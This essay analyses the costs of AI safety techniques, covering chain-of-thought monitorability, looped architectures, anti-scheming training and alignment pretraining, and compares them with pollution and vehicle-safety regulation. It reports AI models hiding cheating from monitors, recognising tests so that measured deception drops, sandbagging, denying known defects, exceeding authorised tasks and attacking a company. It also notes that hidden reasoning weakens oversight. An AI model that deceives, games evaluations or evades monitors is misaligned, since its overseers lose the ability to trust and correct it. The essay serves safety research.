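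In a made-up example, the cost of a training technique falls by 20% each time the number of runs that have used it doubles. The first run costs 100 with the ordinary technique and 110 with a safer one, so the alignment tax is 10%. Developers adopt the ordinary technique, and after 64 runs, or six doublings, its cost is 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26. Researchers use the safer technique only twice, so its cost falls only to 110 × 0.8 = 88, and the tax rises to about 236%. If developers had used the safer technique for all 64 runs, it would cost about 29.

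The tax rises that much only if nothing learned from one technique helps with the other. If every lesson carried over, the safer technique would also cost about 29 and the tax would still be 10%. Process supervision is between these extremes. It runs on the same chips and can use much of the same reinforcement learning software, some of which developers first built for RLHF. But the problem sets and checking programs developers have accumulated for outcome supervision give no information about individual steps.

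The models have also changed in ways that make step grading harder. A solution in the 2022 experiment had about six steps, while DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Long reasoning often includes false starts that the model later corrects. Under the 2022 labelling rules, everything after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, including the correction. Grading the steps of a current model therefore requires labelling far more of them and writing new labelling rules.

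Lock-in is unproven here. DeepSeek tried step grading before the industry had settled on a recipe, and its choice was reasonable on the merits for problems with checkable answers. Nobody has tracked the cost of both methods over time or knows how well step grading would perform after the same amount of work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the many attempts to reproduce R1 within months of its release, and also covers continuing research on step-level rewards.

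Still, if adoption lowers the cost of whatever developers choose, it must also raise the relative cost of what they reject, except where lessons from one technique carry over to the other. A company that measures the cost of a new safety technique compares it with a method that has already had years of engineering. The first measurement therefore overstates what the technique would cost as an industry standard, but not what it would cost a company that adopts it alone. Waiting can increase the relative cost further. If developers follow the advice to leave MONA aside until models are dangerous enough to need it, they will spend the intervening years improving ordinary reinforcement learning.

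## Early cost estimates for training choices aimed at scheming

A developer worried about scheming must choose among techniques with one or two published cost estimates and no long record. Three of these are keeping the chain of thought informative, training models against covert behaviour, and adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text. The argument for discounting early estimates is strongest for the added documents. It is weakest for the chain of thought, because much of that cost is the efficiency a developer gives up, and this loss grows as other companies improve the more efficient alternative.

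### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

A model that plans to cheat often writes the plan in its chain of thought, where someone can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to read the reasoning of models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and look for cheating on programming tasks. This could work far better than watching only actions and outputs, even when the second model was GPT-4o, which is weaker than o3-mini. The opportunity to monitor reasoning this way is new. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that convinced the company it could scale up reasoning models came in mid-2023.

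Baker and colleagues advised in 2025 against strongly penalising a model's bad thoughts during training, because a model under such pressure can learn to keep misbehaving while leaving its intent out of its written reasoning. A developer who follows this advice gives up a training signal that might have improved the model. Baker and colleagues called this loss a "monitorability tax".

Engineering can't do much to reduce a cost of this kind, because practice doesn't make a company better at refraining from something. A company can still break the rule by accident. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

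In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI still aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. They also promised that the company would publish monitorability results for its new reasoning models for as long as it relies on chain-of-thought monitoring.

### What readable reasoning costs in computing

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability tax" to mean the extra computing a developer uses to get answers from a model whose reasoning is easier to read. The researchers built 13 evaluations in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and predicts something about its behaviour, such as whether a hint changed the answer. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it caught by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears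 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

To test the effect of model size, researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This makes sense because a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can happen before it writes anything.

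Suppose a large model uses ten units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses two units per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The large model uses 10,000 units in total and the small one 16,000, so the tax is 60%. But a developer with 16,000 units could also let the large model write 1,600 tokens, and it would probably do slightly better than the small one. OpenAI also calls that gap in ability a monitorability tax, and describes it as small. Which of the two measures matters depends on what the company would otherwise have sold.

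Neither figure includes the customer's time, and eight times as many tokens means a longer wait unless the small model also generates them eight times as fast. The researchers trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes was well off the trend, so chance may have affected the result. They also measured ability on tasks much like the ones in training. The true tax could be higher or lower than this estimate.

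The first measurement of the benefit also needed correcting. In the original results, monitorability seemed to drop late in a reinforcement learning run on a test of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues later traced this to noise. For each problem, the test compared 30 attempts using a prompt that encouraged sandbagging with 30 attempts without it, and kept the problem if the prompt seemed to have an effect. Even when the prompt does nothing, about half the problems seem to show an effect by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing sandbagging that never happened. The researchers now choose problems using 60% of the attempts and score the monitor on the rest. From about step 600 of the run, too few real cases remain to report a score. A company that acted on the original results would have spent money to fight a decline that the test gave no good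 evidence for.

One of OpenAI's experiments suggests a way to reduce the cost. After a model has answered, the developer asks a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and the monitor reads the reasoning the model writes before replying. This helped most when the model had reasoned little the first time, and the reasoning was more revealing than the replies. Because the question comes afterwards, the developer can ask it only in the conversations it wants to inspect, much as Anthropic runs its full misuse classifier only on traffic that a probe has flagged. The results are preliminary, but this is the kind of saving we would expect if the optimistic argument is right.

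### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Companies have a commercial incentive to shorten their models' reasoning, because they pay for every token the models write. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, imitated that pressure by training gpt-oss-120b to keep its reasoning short. Another model graded each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained the necessary steps and whether a person could follow it. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

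They then tried to repair the damage with further training. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question x, each followed by an answer. For a chain z and its answer o, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) × [log π(o|x, z) − log(the average of π(o|x, z′) over all the chains z′)],

where π(o|x, z) is the probability of the answer given that chain and |o| is the answer's length. Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would tell a monitor nothing about what the model was going to do.

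This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one. It could still raise its reward by developing a private code, in which an innocent phrase stands for a certain answer. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues added a penalty for changing which answers follow a given chain of thought.

The table shows the results for the most heavily shortened model, under the looser of two limits on such changes.

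| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Saving in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Scores on MMLU-Pro and AIME held steady or improved, so the drawback was length rather than reduced ability. The repair worked best on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because the training questions came from the same collection.

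The method had a worse trade-off on a model whose reasoning had not already been shortened, at least on the science questions. The stricter limit made the reasoning 14% longer and raised the share of chains containing a passage that clearly affected the final answer from 41.9% to 43.4%. The looser limit made the reasoning 62% longer and raised that share to 45.5%. The margin of error was about seven points, so both increases in the share could be due to chance.

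The gains were clearer when the aim was to predict harmful answers. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a monitor predicted whether a 7-billion-parameter model's responses would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged across safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. Anwar and colleagues also repaired a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The share of its cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the share of attempts in which it cheated fell from 86% to 27%.

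The researchers had damaged these models on purpose, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models. Still, adoption could well make the method cheaper, because unlike abstaining from grading, it has settings to tune, and it reuses the groups of answers that GRPO already generates. The danger is that the engineer responsible for the computing bill, who sees the length of the reasoning every day, would save money in the easiest way, by tightening the limit on that length until the method does very little.

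### GPT-6 Astra's architecture

A design that needs less written reasoning threatens the method more directly. In September 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) described a report by The Information that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release. The technique, also called looped transformers, can make a model considerably cheaper to run.

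An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one sends the result back through the same layers several times before writing the next token. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) cites a 2025 Google paper in which a block of k layers, looped L times, came close on many reasoning tasks to an ordinary model with k × L layers. Twelve layers looped four times would then perform roughly as well as 48 layers on those tasks, with only the parameters of 12. In another experiment, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters performed about as well as an ordinary one with 50 billion.

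Researchers were alarmed because the steps inside the loops are lists of numbers rather than sentences. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several experts predicted that Astra itself might still be readable, but that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

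Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and he and colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to 凤凰网, he said the computation in OpenAI's most advanced models was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki's position was awkward because he had co-written a paper asking developers to report this sort of change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from most of the leading laboratories, called the opportunity for monitoring "fragile".

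In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a greatly expanded set of tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Astra was also much better than its predecessors at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design.

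Looping is probably only part of the explanation. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it says the reasoning is still legible. In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identified a more general cause. Models do more without written reasoning when their base model has a lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. (A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens.) Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the link between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

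Pachocki was right that monitoring would get harder even without a change of architecture, but the same research, which he helped supervise, found that some architectural changes add to the problem. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, but notes that both of its measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

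This counts against the idea that the monitorability tax will shrink with adoption. Suppose looping lets a model reach the same answers with a third less computing. A company that refuses to use it then needs 1.5 times as much computing as its rivals, a tax of 50%. If years of work on looped models raise the saving to two thirds, the company needs three times as much, a tax of 200%, even though its own model is no less efficient than before. The tax on step grading may have grown in the same way once developers settled on grading final answers.

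Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's ability comes from looping. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from logic puzzles, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka also questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. But a company considering a ban on looping will look at scores like Astra's and fear that the ban would sacrifice much of that ability.

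If every leading developer refused to loop its models, none would lose customers by refusing. Davies and Bearman think most developers do value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to accept the competitive disadvantage without some assurance that the others will too. They want developers to publish a standard set of measurements. They acknowledge that Astra is a discouraging precedent, because OpenAI disclosed the decrease in monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway.

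### Training against covert behaviour

The anti-scheming training that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested in 2025 is closer to an ordinary safety technique. It targets covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, which told the model not to deceive anyone strategically and to raise conflicts between its instructions openly. They then used deliberative alignment, the method by which OpenAI had taught o1 and o3 its safety policies:

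1. The model works through situations with the principles in front of it, writing out its reasoning.
2. Training teaches it to reproduce the good examples without seeing the principles.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that a grader, who does see the principles, judges to follow them.

On tests that differed from the training situations, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. Both rates fell about thirtyfold.

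In an extreme case, the trained models' greater awareness of being tested could explain the entire fall in the measured rate of covert action. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so 16.25% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 16.25%, or 13%. If training changes nothing but recognition, raising it to 97.5%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, but the model is as dangerous as before. The real models were almost certainly not like this, but the headline figures alone could not rule it out.

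The evidence about whether models recognized tests came largely from the chain of thought, where they sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested. A company that makes its models cheaper by having them write less would therefore lose its best way of checking whether anti-scheming training works. The training also directly influences the chain of thought, because its second step trains the model on written reasoning, though this is different from punishing bad thoughts. Davies and Bearman add that the anti-scheming researchers found models drifting away from standard English in their reasoning, which makes a plan harder to notice even when the model writes it down.

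OpenAI's announcement described the benefit in detail but gave no cost estimate, so the likely sources of cost are clearer than their size. The development tax should be modest for a company that already uses deliberative alignment, since only the principles and training situations are new. A performance tax could arise when a model stops to report a problem and a less scrupulous one would have finished the job, though customers may not mind if the finished job would have been a fake. OpenAI also described narrower training that taught GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossible or unclear. This is the part of anti-scheming training that customers would pay for. It is unclear whether any released model has had the full version.

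### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A year later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

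This is a time-to-deployment tax of roughly two to six weeks, depending on when in October the launch would have been. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, two weeks is worth roughly a 6–9% saving in computing costs, and six weeks roughly a 17–23% saving. The true cost may be lower, since OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, or higher, because the work that went only into GPT-6.1 was wasted.

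Once a bad result in an alignment test can delay a flagship product, the company has a strong reason to want anti-scheming training, even if its customers don't. Engineers who can get a model through those tests a month earlier save the company a lot of money. Adoption is supposed to lower costs by creating this kind of incentive. The situation is also better than in April 2025, when no required test could have stopped the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

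The same incentive rewards anything else that helps a model pass the tests, including getting better at recognising them. OpenAI would need to keep some tests away from the people who do the training, and keep replacing those tests as models learn to recognise them. Anthropic had an advantage with its misuse classifiers because it could pay people to break them and count the successes, whereas nobody can yet offer a reward for catching a model that schemes only when it is sure it is unobserved.

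### Documents about well-behaved AI

The estimate for alignment pretraining is the most complete of the three because Tice and colleagues measured both alignment and capability in the same models. The models made far fewer misaligned choices and scored two to four points lower on capability tests.

The method is based on the idea that a model learns from its training text how AI systems usually behave, and much of what people have written about AI describes it going wrong. When Tice and colleagues instead added documents about AI systems behaving badly, misaligned choices became more common. The improvement therefore came from what the documents said, not just from extra text about AI. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

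The documents themselves would cost a large developer almost nothing. If it pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, makes 1% of them synthetic, and can generate text for $0.50 per million tokens, the 100 billion synthetic tokens would cost $50,000. Adding documents only at the end of training took about a tenth as many, which would reduce the cost to $5,000. Nearly all of the tax is the lost points, and that loss should shrink once a developer tunes its training mix with these documents included.

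But the engineers who do the tuning could also weaken the effect without noticing, since small changes in such documents can matter a lot. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment in which researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on synthetic documents, first to conceal defects in a product and then to know that a monitor was reading its reasoning and that it might be shut down if caught. None of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning. In conversations where the product had a defect, the model still denied it 56% of the time, and the monitor caught only 40% of those denials. The experiment used later training on a narrow subject rather than pretraining, but a developer could easily include a seemingly helpful explanation of how companies catch scheming models and get the opposite of what it wanted.

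Alignment pretraining is less likely than readable reasoning to be replaced by a more efficient method, because it doesn't constrain the model's design or lengthen its answers. But its effect could weaken, because reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training compute than it did in 2022, and each increase creates more opportunity to override what the model learned from documents. A company could test for this by repeating the experiment on a larger model, with several runs of each version, and counting the misaligned choices again after its own reinforcement learning.

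## Predicted and actual costs of pollution and vehicle safety rules

Governments have been predicting the cost of safety for longer than AI developers have. US agencies have had to forecast the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, and economists have compared some of those forecasts with what companies later spent. The forecasts of total cost were more often too high than too low, but some rules cost less than expected because they provided less protection than expected. The evidence that regulators overestimate the cost of a given amount of protection is weak, so these comparisons give only weak support for discounting early estimates.

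### Forecasts checked against outcomes

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts with later studies for 28 rules, most of them from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The researchers generally called a forecast accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it. By that standard, agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

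However, an earlier version of the study (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson 1999) found that EPA and OSHA had overestimated the unit cost (such as the cost of removing a ton of a pollutant) for six rules and underestimated it for another six.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A regulator expects 100 factories to install one $200,000 filter each, for a total of $20 million. Each filter costs $200,000 as predicted, but only 60 factories install one. The total is then $12 million, or 40% below the forecast, and the public gets 40% less protection.

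OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, which expose steelworkers to toxic fumes, cost industry far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. OSHA had expected companies to meet a rule on lead by cleaning the air, but they mostly gave workers protective gear instead. The gear protected workers, but years later the air in the plants still contained extremely high levels of lead. Harrington and colleagues point out that a high unit cost can lead to a low total cost, because it gives companies a reason to look for ways around the rule.

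Later reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. In 2005 the White House budget office examined 40 rules with comparable figures and found that 16 cost forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 comparisons from nine new case studies, which show a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

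EPA also checked its own cost estimates. *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*, by Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, describes four case studies that applied a common framework to five rules. EPA (2014) acknowledged that a shortage of cost data often limited the results. The interim findings had seemed to show that EPA overestimated costs, but AGC, a construction industry group, objected in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that its members' experience was the exact opposite. Both parties had an interest in the result, the group in making regulation look expensive and EPA in making it look cheap.

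*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways from those EPA had assumed. This may be the most useful finding for AI. A forecast can estimate the cost of a method correctly and still be wrong because few companies end up using that method.

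### Why frequent overestimates may not show bias

Simpson (2011) argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that even a long run of overestimates would not prove that forecasts are biased, because a few rules usually cost far more than the rest. If nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, the average is $100 million. A regulator who can't tell in advance which rule will be expensive, and so forecasts $100 million every time, is right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

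Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the regulator forecasts 100. The forecast is either twice the actual cost or two thirds of it. Those ratios average 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate, although the forecast is unbiased.

Simpson instead fitted a straight line relating forecasts to later costs for 18 rules. Unbiased forecasts should give a line with a slope of 1 that passes through zero. The fitted slope was 0.95 and the intercept −0.09, both close enough to those values for chance to explain the difference. The test could easily have missed a moderate bias because it covered so few rules, only one of them from EPA. Individual forecasts were poor, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost.

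A new AI safety technique may well cost less than first estimated, but it may still be a mistake for a developer to budget less than the estimate, because an occasional expensive failure can cancel out many small savings.

### Sulphur dioxide trading

The US acid rain programme is the most common example given by people who think regulators overestimate costs. Under a 1990 law, the government capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and gave the plants allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions below its allocation could sell its spare allowances to a plant that had not.

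Some early industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 a ton. According to Harrington and colleagues, allowances sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 by early 1999, which is 90–95% less. That comparison exaggerates the fall because it uses the highest forecast from an industry that opposed the rule. But costs were also well below the government's forecasts.

Better engineering explains part of the difference. Forecasters expected scrubbers, which clean a plant's exhaust gas, to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide and to work about 85% of the time. In practice they removed about 95% and worked more than 95% of the time. A scrubber therefore removed about 90 of every 100 tons a plant produced, instead of the expected 70. If it cost the same to buy and run, each ton removed cost a little over a fifth less.

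But scrubbers accounted for only 28% of the reductions in the programme's first phase, while 59% came from plants that switched to low-sulphur coal or blended it with their usual supply. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) trace much of this shift to railway deregulation in 1976 and 1980, which was unrelated to acid rain. The average cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions from the plants to be covered were already falling before the programme began in 1995.

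Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways, and these would have happened without the programme. Cheap rail freight also lowered the cost of many of the other reductions, so a third understates how much it contributed to the savings. Resources' *Regulating in the Dark* attributes most of the lower-than-expected cost to rail deregulation.

Nobody can fully separate the two causes, because using the cheaper coal also took some engineering. Forecasters had assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulphur coal, but after experiments and minor modifications some plants could use 40%. The programme let plants benefit from using more of this coal, which a law requiring a scrubber at every plant might not have done.

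The savings did not come from weaker protection. Instruments measured each plant's emissions continuously, a plant paid $2,000 for every ton above its allowances, and compliance was nearly 100%. Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' emissions fell by 36% while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Even with a well-measured target, the programme's results differed from its purpose, mostly for the better. It did less than expected for lakes and forests, which recover slowly from acid, but the reduction in fine particles had very large health benefits that lawmakers had not anticipated.

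### Car safety devices and the learning curve

Cars provide a more direct test of whether making more of something lowers its cost. The usual model is the learning curve,

cost = C₁ · x^(−b),

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the total number produced so far, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, producers have made 1,024 times as many units, and the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of what it was at first.

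The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found much slower learning. Its contractors take cars apart and work out what each component costs to make. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) reports that they did this twice for five devices, once to support a rule and again about five years later. The last column of the table extends each learning rate to ten doublings.

| Device | Fall in cost per doubling | Cost left after ten doublings |
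|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 13% | 25% |
| Adjustable head restraints | 9% | 39% |
| Driver air bags | 7% | 48% |
| Dual brake cylinders | 5% | 60% |
| Lap and shoulder belts | 4% | 66% |

Even these rates may slightly overstate the fall in costs. NHTSA left out energy-absorbing steering columns, whose cost rose slightly between its two estimates, because the technology had changed so much.

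The third brake light, which became compulsory on new cars from the 1986 model year, cost about twice what NHTSA had forecast, according to Harrington and colleagues. Contractors who took apart cars from 1986 and 1987 put the cost at $13.50 in 2019 dollars. NHTSA had no later measurement, so it applied its average cost reduction of 7% per doubling of cumulative production and estimated a cost of $9.12 by 2019. If the original forecast was half the measured cost, or about $6.75, the estimated cost was still above it after more than 30 years of assumed learning.

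Most of the estimated saving came early. The cost fell by 86 cents in the second year, when total production roughly doubled, but by only 3 cents between 2018 and 2019. At a constant rate of production, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Total use of an AI technique could double much faster, because developers can run a program billions of times without building a factory.

NHTSA came closer with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Before requiring the device, NHTSA expected it to cost $111 in 2005 dollars. *What Does All That Safety Technology on Your Vehicle Really Cost?* (Blincoe, 2018) gives $103 for 2012 models. If that is in 2012 dollars, it is 19% below the forecast, which is $127 after adjusting for inflation. But the $103 figure assumes that costs fell as manufacturers gained experience, so it is not independent evidence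 that they did.

For rules on roof strength and fuel leaks, NHTSA assumed that costs would fall by only 2% per doubling. Manufacturers meet these rules through the design of the whole car and have to design and test each new model separately, so there is no standard part to make more cheaply. The cost of anti-scheming training may fall more like that of a strong roof than that of an air bag if developers have to adapt and test the training again for every new model.

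### Learning or general progress

A falling cost can fit the learning curve perfectly even if nobody has learned anything from production. Suppose output doubles every year while cheaper materials and electronics cut the cost by 20% a year. A graph of cost against total output will show a 20% fall per doubling, but the cost would have fallen just as fast if output had stayed the same. A falling cost can also increase output, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

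The problem is worse for AI because adoption and computing costs can both change quickly. Suppose use of a safety technique grows tenfold in a year, which is about 3.3 doublings, while general progress cuts the cost of the computing it needs to a fifth. The technique will seem to get 38% cheaper with each doubling, even though nobody has improved the technique itself.

Simpson describes a 2009 study by Larry Dale and colleagues of refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances. It used statistical methods to separate the effect of efficiency rules on prices from the effects of scale, general technical progress and stronger competition. Even after this adjustment, the government's forecasts were generally too high. To do the same for an AI safety technique, researchers would need records from many models that differed in when and how much they used it. Nobody has published such records.

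### Which technologies attract research

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous modelled why research might keep improving a dirty technology instead of a clean one. In each period, scientists work on whichever technology promises more profit. An improvement is worth more if the technology has a larger market or is already more advanced, but a higher price favours the technology that is behind.

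If scientists are equally likely to succeed with either technology, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where A_c and A_d are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, α is the share of machines in production costs, and ε measures how easily one technology can replace the other. Suppose that clean technology is half as productive, α is one third and ε is 3. The exponent is then 4/3, and clean research pays only about 40% as much as dirty research. Scientists therefore choose the dirty technology, and the gap widens, which is another route to lock-in.

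A temporary tax on a polluting technology and a research subsidy for a clean one can shift research to the clean one if the two are close enough substitutes. Once the clean technology is ahead, scientists keep working on it because it is profitable, so the tax and subsidy can end. Delay makes the shift more expensive because the polluting technology's lead grows.

The result changes when the technologies are complements, meaning that people need both. With ε at 0.5, the exponent is negative and research on the lagging technology is about 26% more profitable. This may help explain why some AI safety techniques have attracted more engineering than others. Grading reasoning steps competes with grading final answers, so a developer can choose whichever works better. A misuse classifier runs alongside the model it guards, and a company that has decided it cannot sell the model without one has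 a strong reason to make the classifier cheaper.

The prospect of adoption can lower a technology's cost before adoption begins, as it did when the US phased out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When EPA first estimated the cost of the phaseout, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute HFC-134a. Companies began looking hard for alternatives while the rule was still being written, and from 1991 most new US car air conditioners used HFC-134a.

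### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The model assumes that technology sold as clean actually is. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States that met the limits on nitrogen oxides only in the laboratory. The cars' software detected official tests from steering wheel position, speed and other signals, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

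Running the pollution controls all the time would have used more fuel and worn out some parts faster. By switching them off outside the official tests, Volkswagen could offer the fuel economy and performance that customers noticed and still get clean test results. Anyone who compared the forecast cost of the rule with the cost of these cars, and relied on the tests to measure the benefit, would have wrongly concluded that Volkswagen had met the rule for less than forecast.

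Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit. The test worked because the company's engineers had not designed the software to detect it.

Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but the counterargument about AI does not depend on deliberate cheating. In catastrophic overfitting, ordinary training produced image classifiers that passed one test and failed a stronger one. A language model may also learn during training to recognise tests, without any engineer programming it to do so. Researchers can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring a model's intentions.

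### Compulsory rules and voluntary techniques

Most of these rules were compulsory. A car maker that found air bags too expensive could make them cheaper or lobby against the rule, but it could not legally leave them out. Its competitors had to pay for them too. An AI developer that finds a safety technique too expensive can usually drop it, so it has less need to find ways to lower the cost. The costs of these rules are therefore better evidence of what would happen if governments required a technique than of what will happen if a few companies try it.

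The people who first estimate the cost of an AI safety technique also have different incentives from those who estimate the cost of a regulation. Harrington and colleagues ask why stadiums, railways and weapons so often go over budget if technical progress makes regulations cheaper than expected. One reason is that officials and contractors both want such projects to go ahead, while companies facing a new rule complain if the forecast is too low. Researchers who publish a new AI safety technique usually want others to adopt it, so their incentives are closer to those of a city proposing a stadium. Their estimate may be too high because they tested an unpolished version, but they have little reason to search for costs they missed.

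The biggest difference between these rules and AI safety rules is how much freedom they can safely give companies. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends letting companies choose how to comply, because this generally lowers costs. The government could allow this in the sulphur dioxide programme because it measured every ton emitted, whichever method a plant used. If a government required AI developers to reduce scheming but let them choose how, the cheapest way to comply might be to train models to recognise when they are being tested. Requiring a particular technique would avoid some of that risk, but would also rule out unexpected methods like those companies used to comply with most of the EPA rules.
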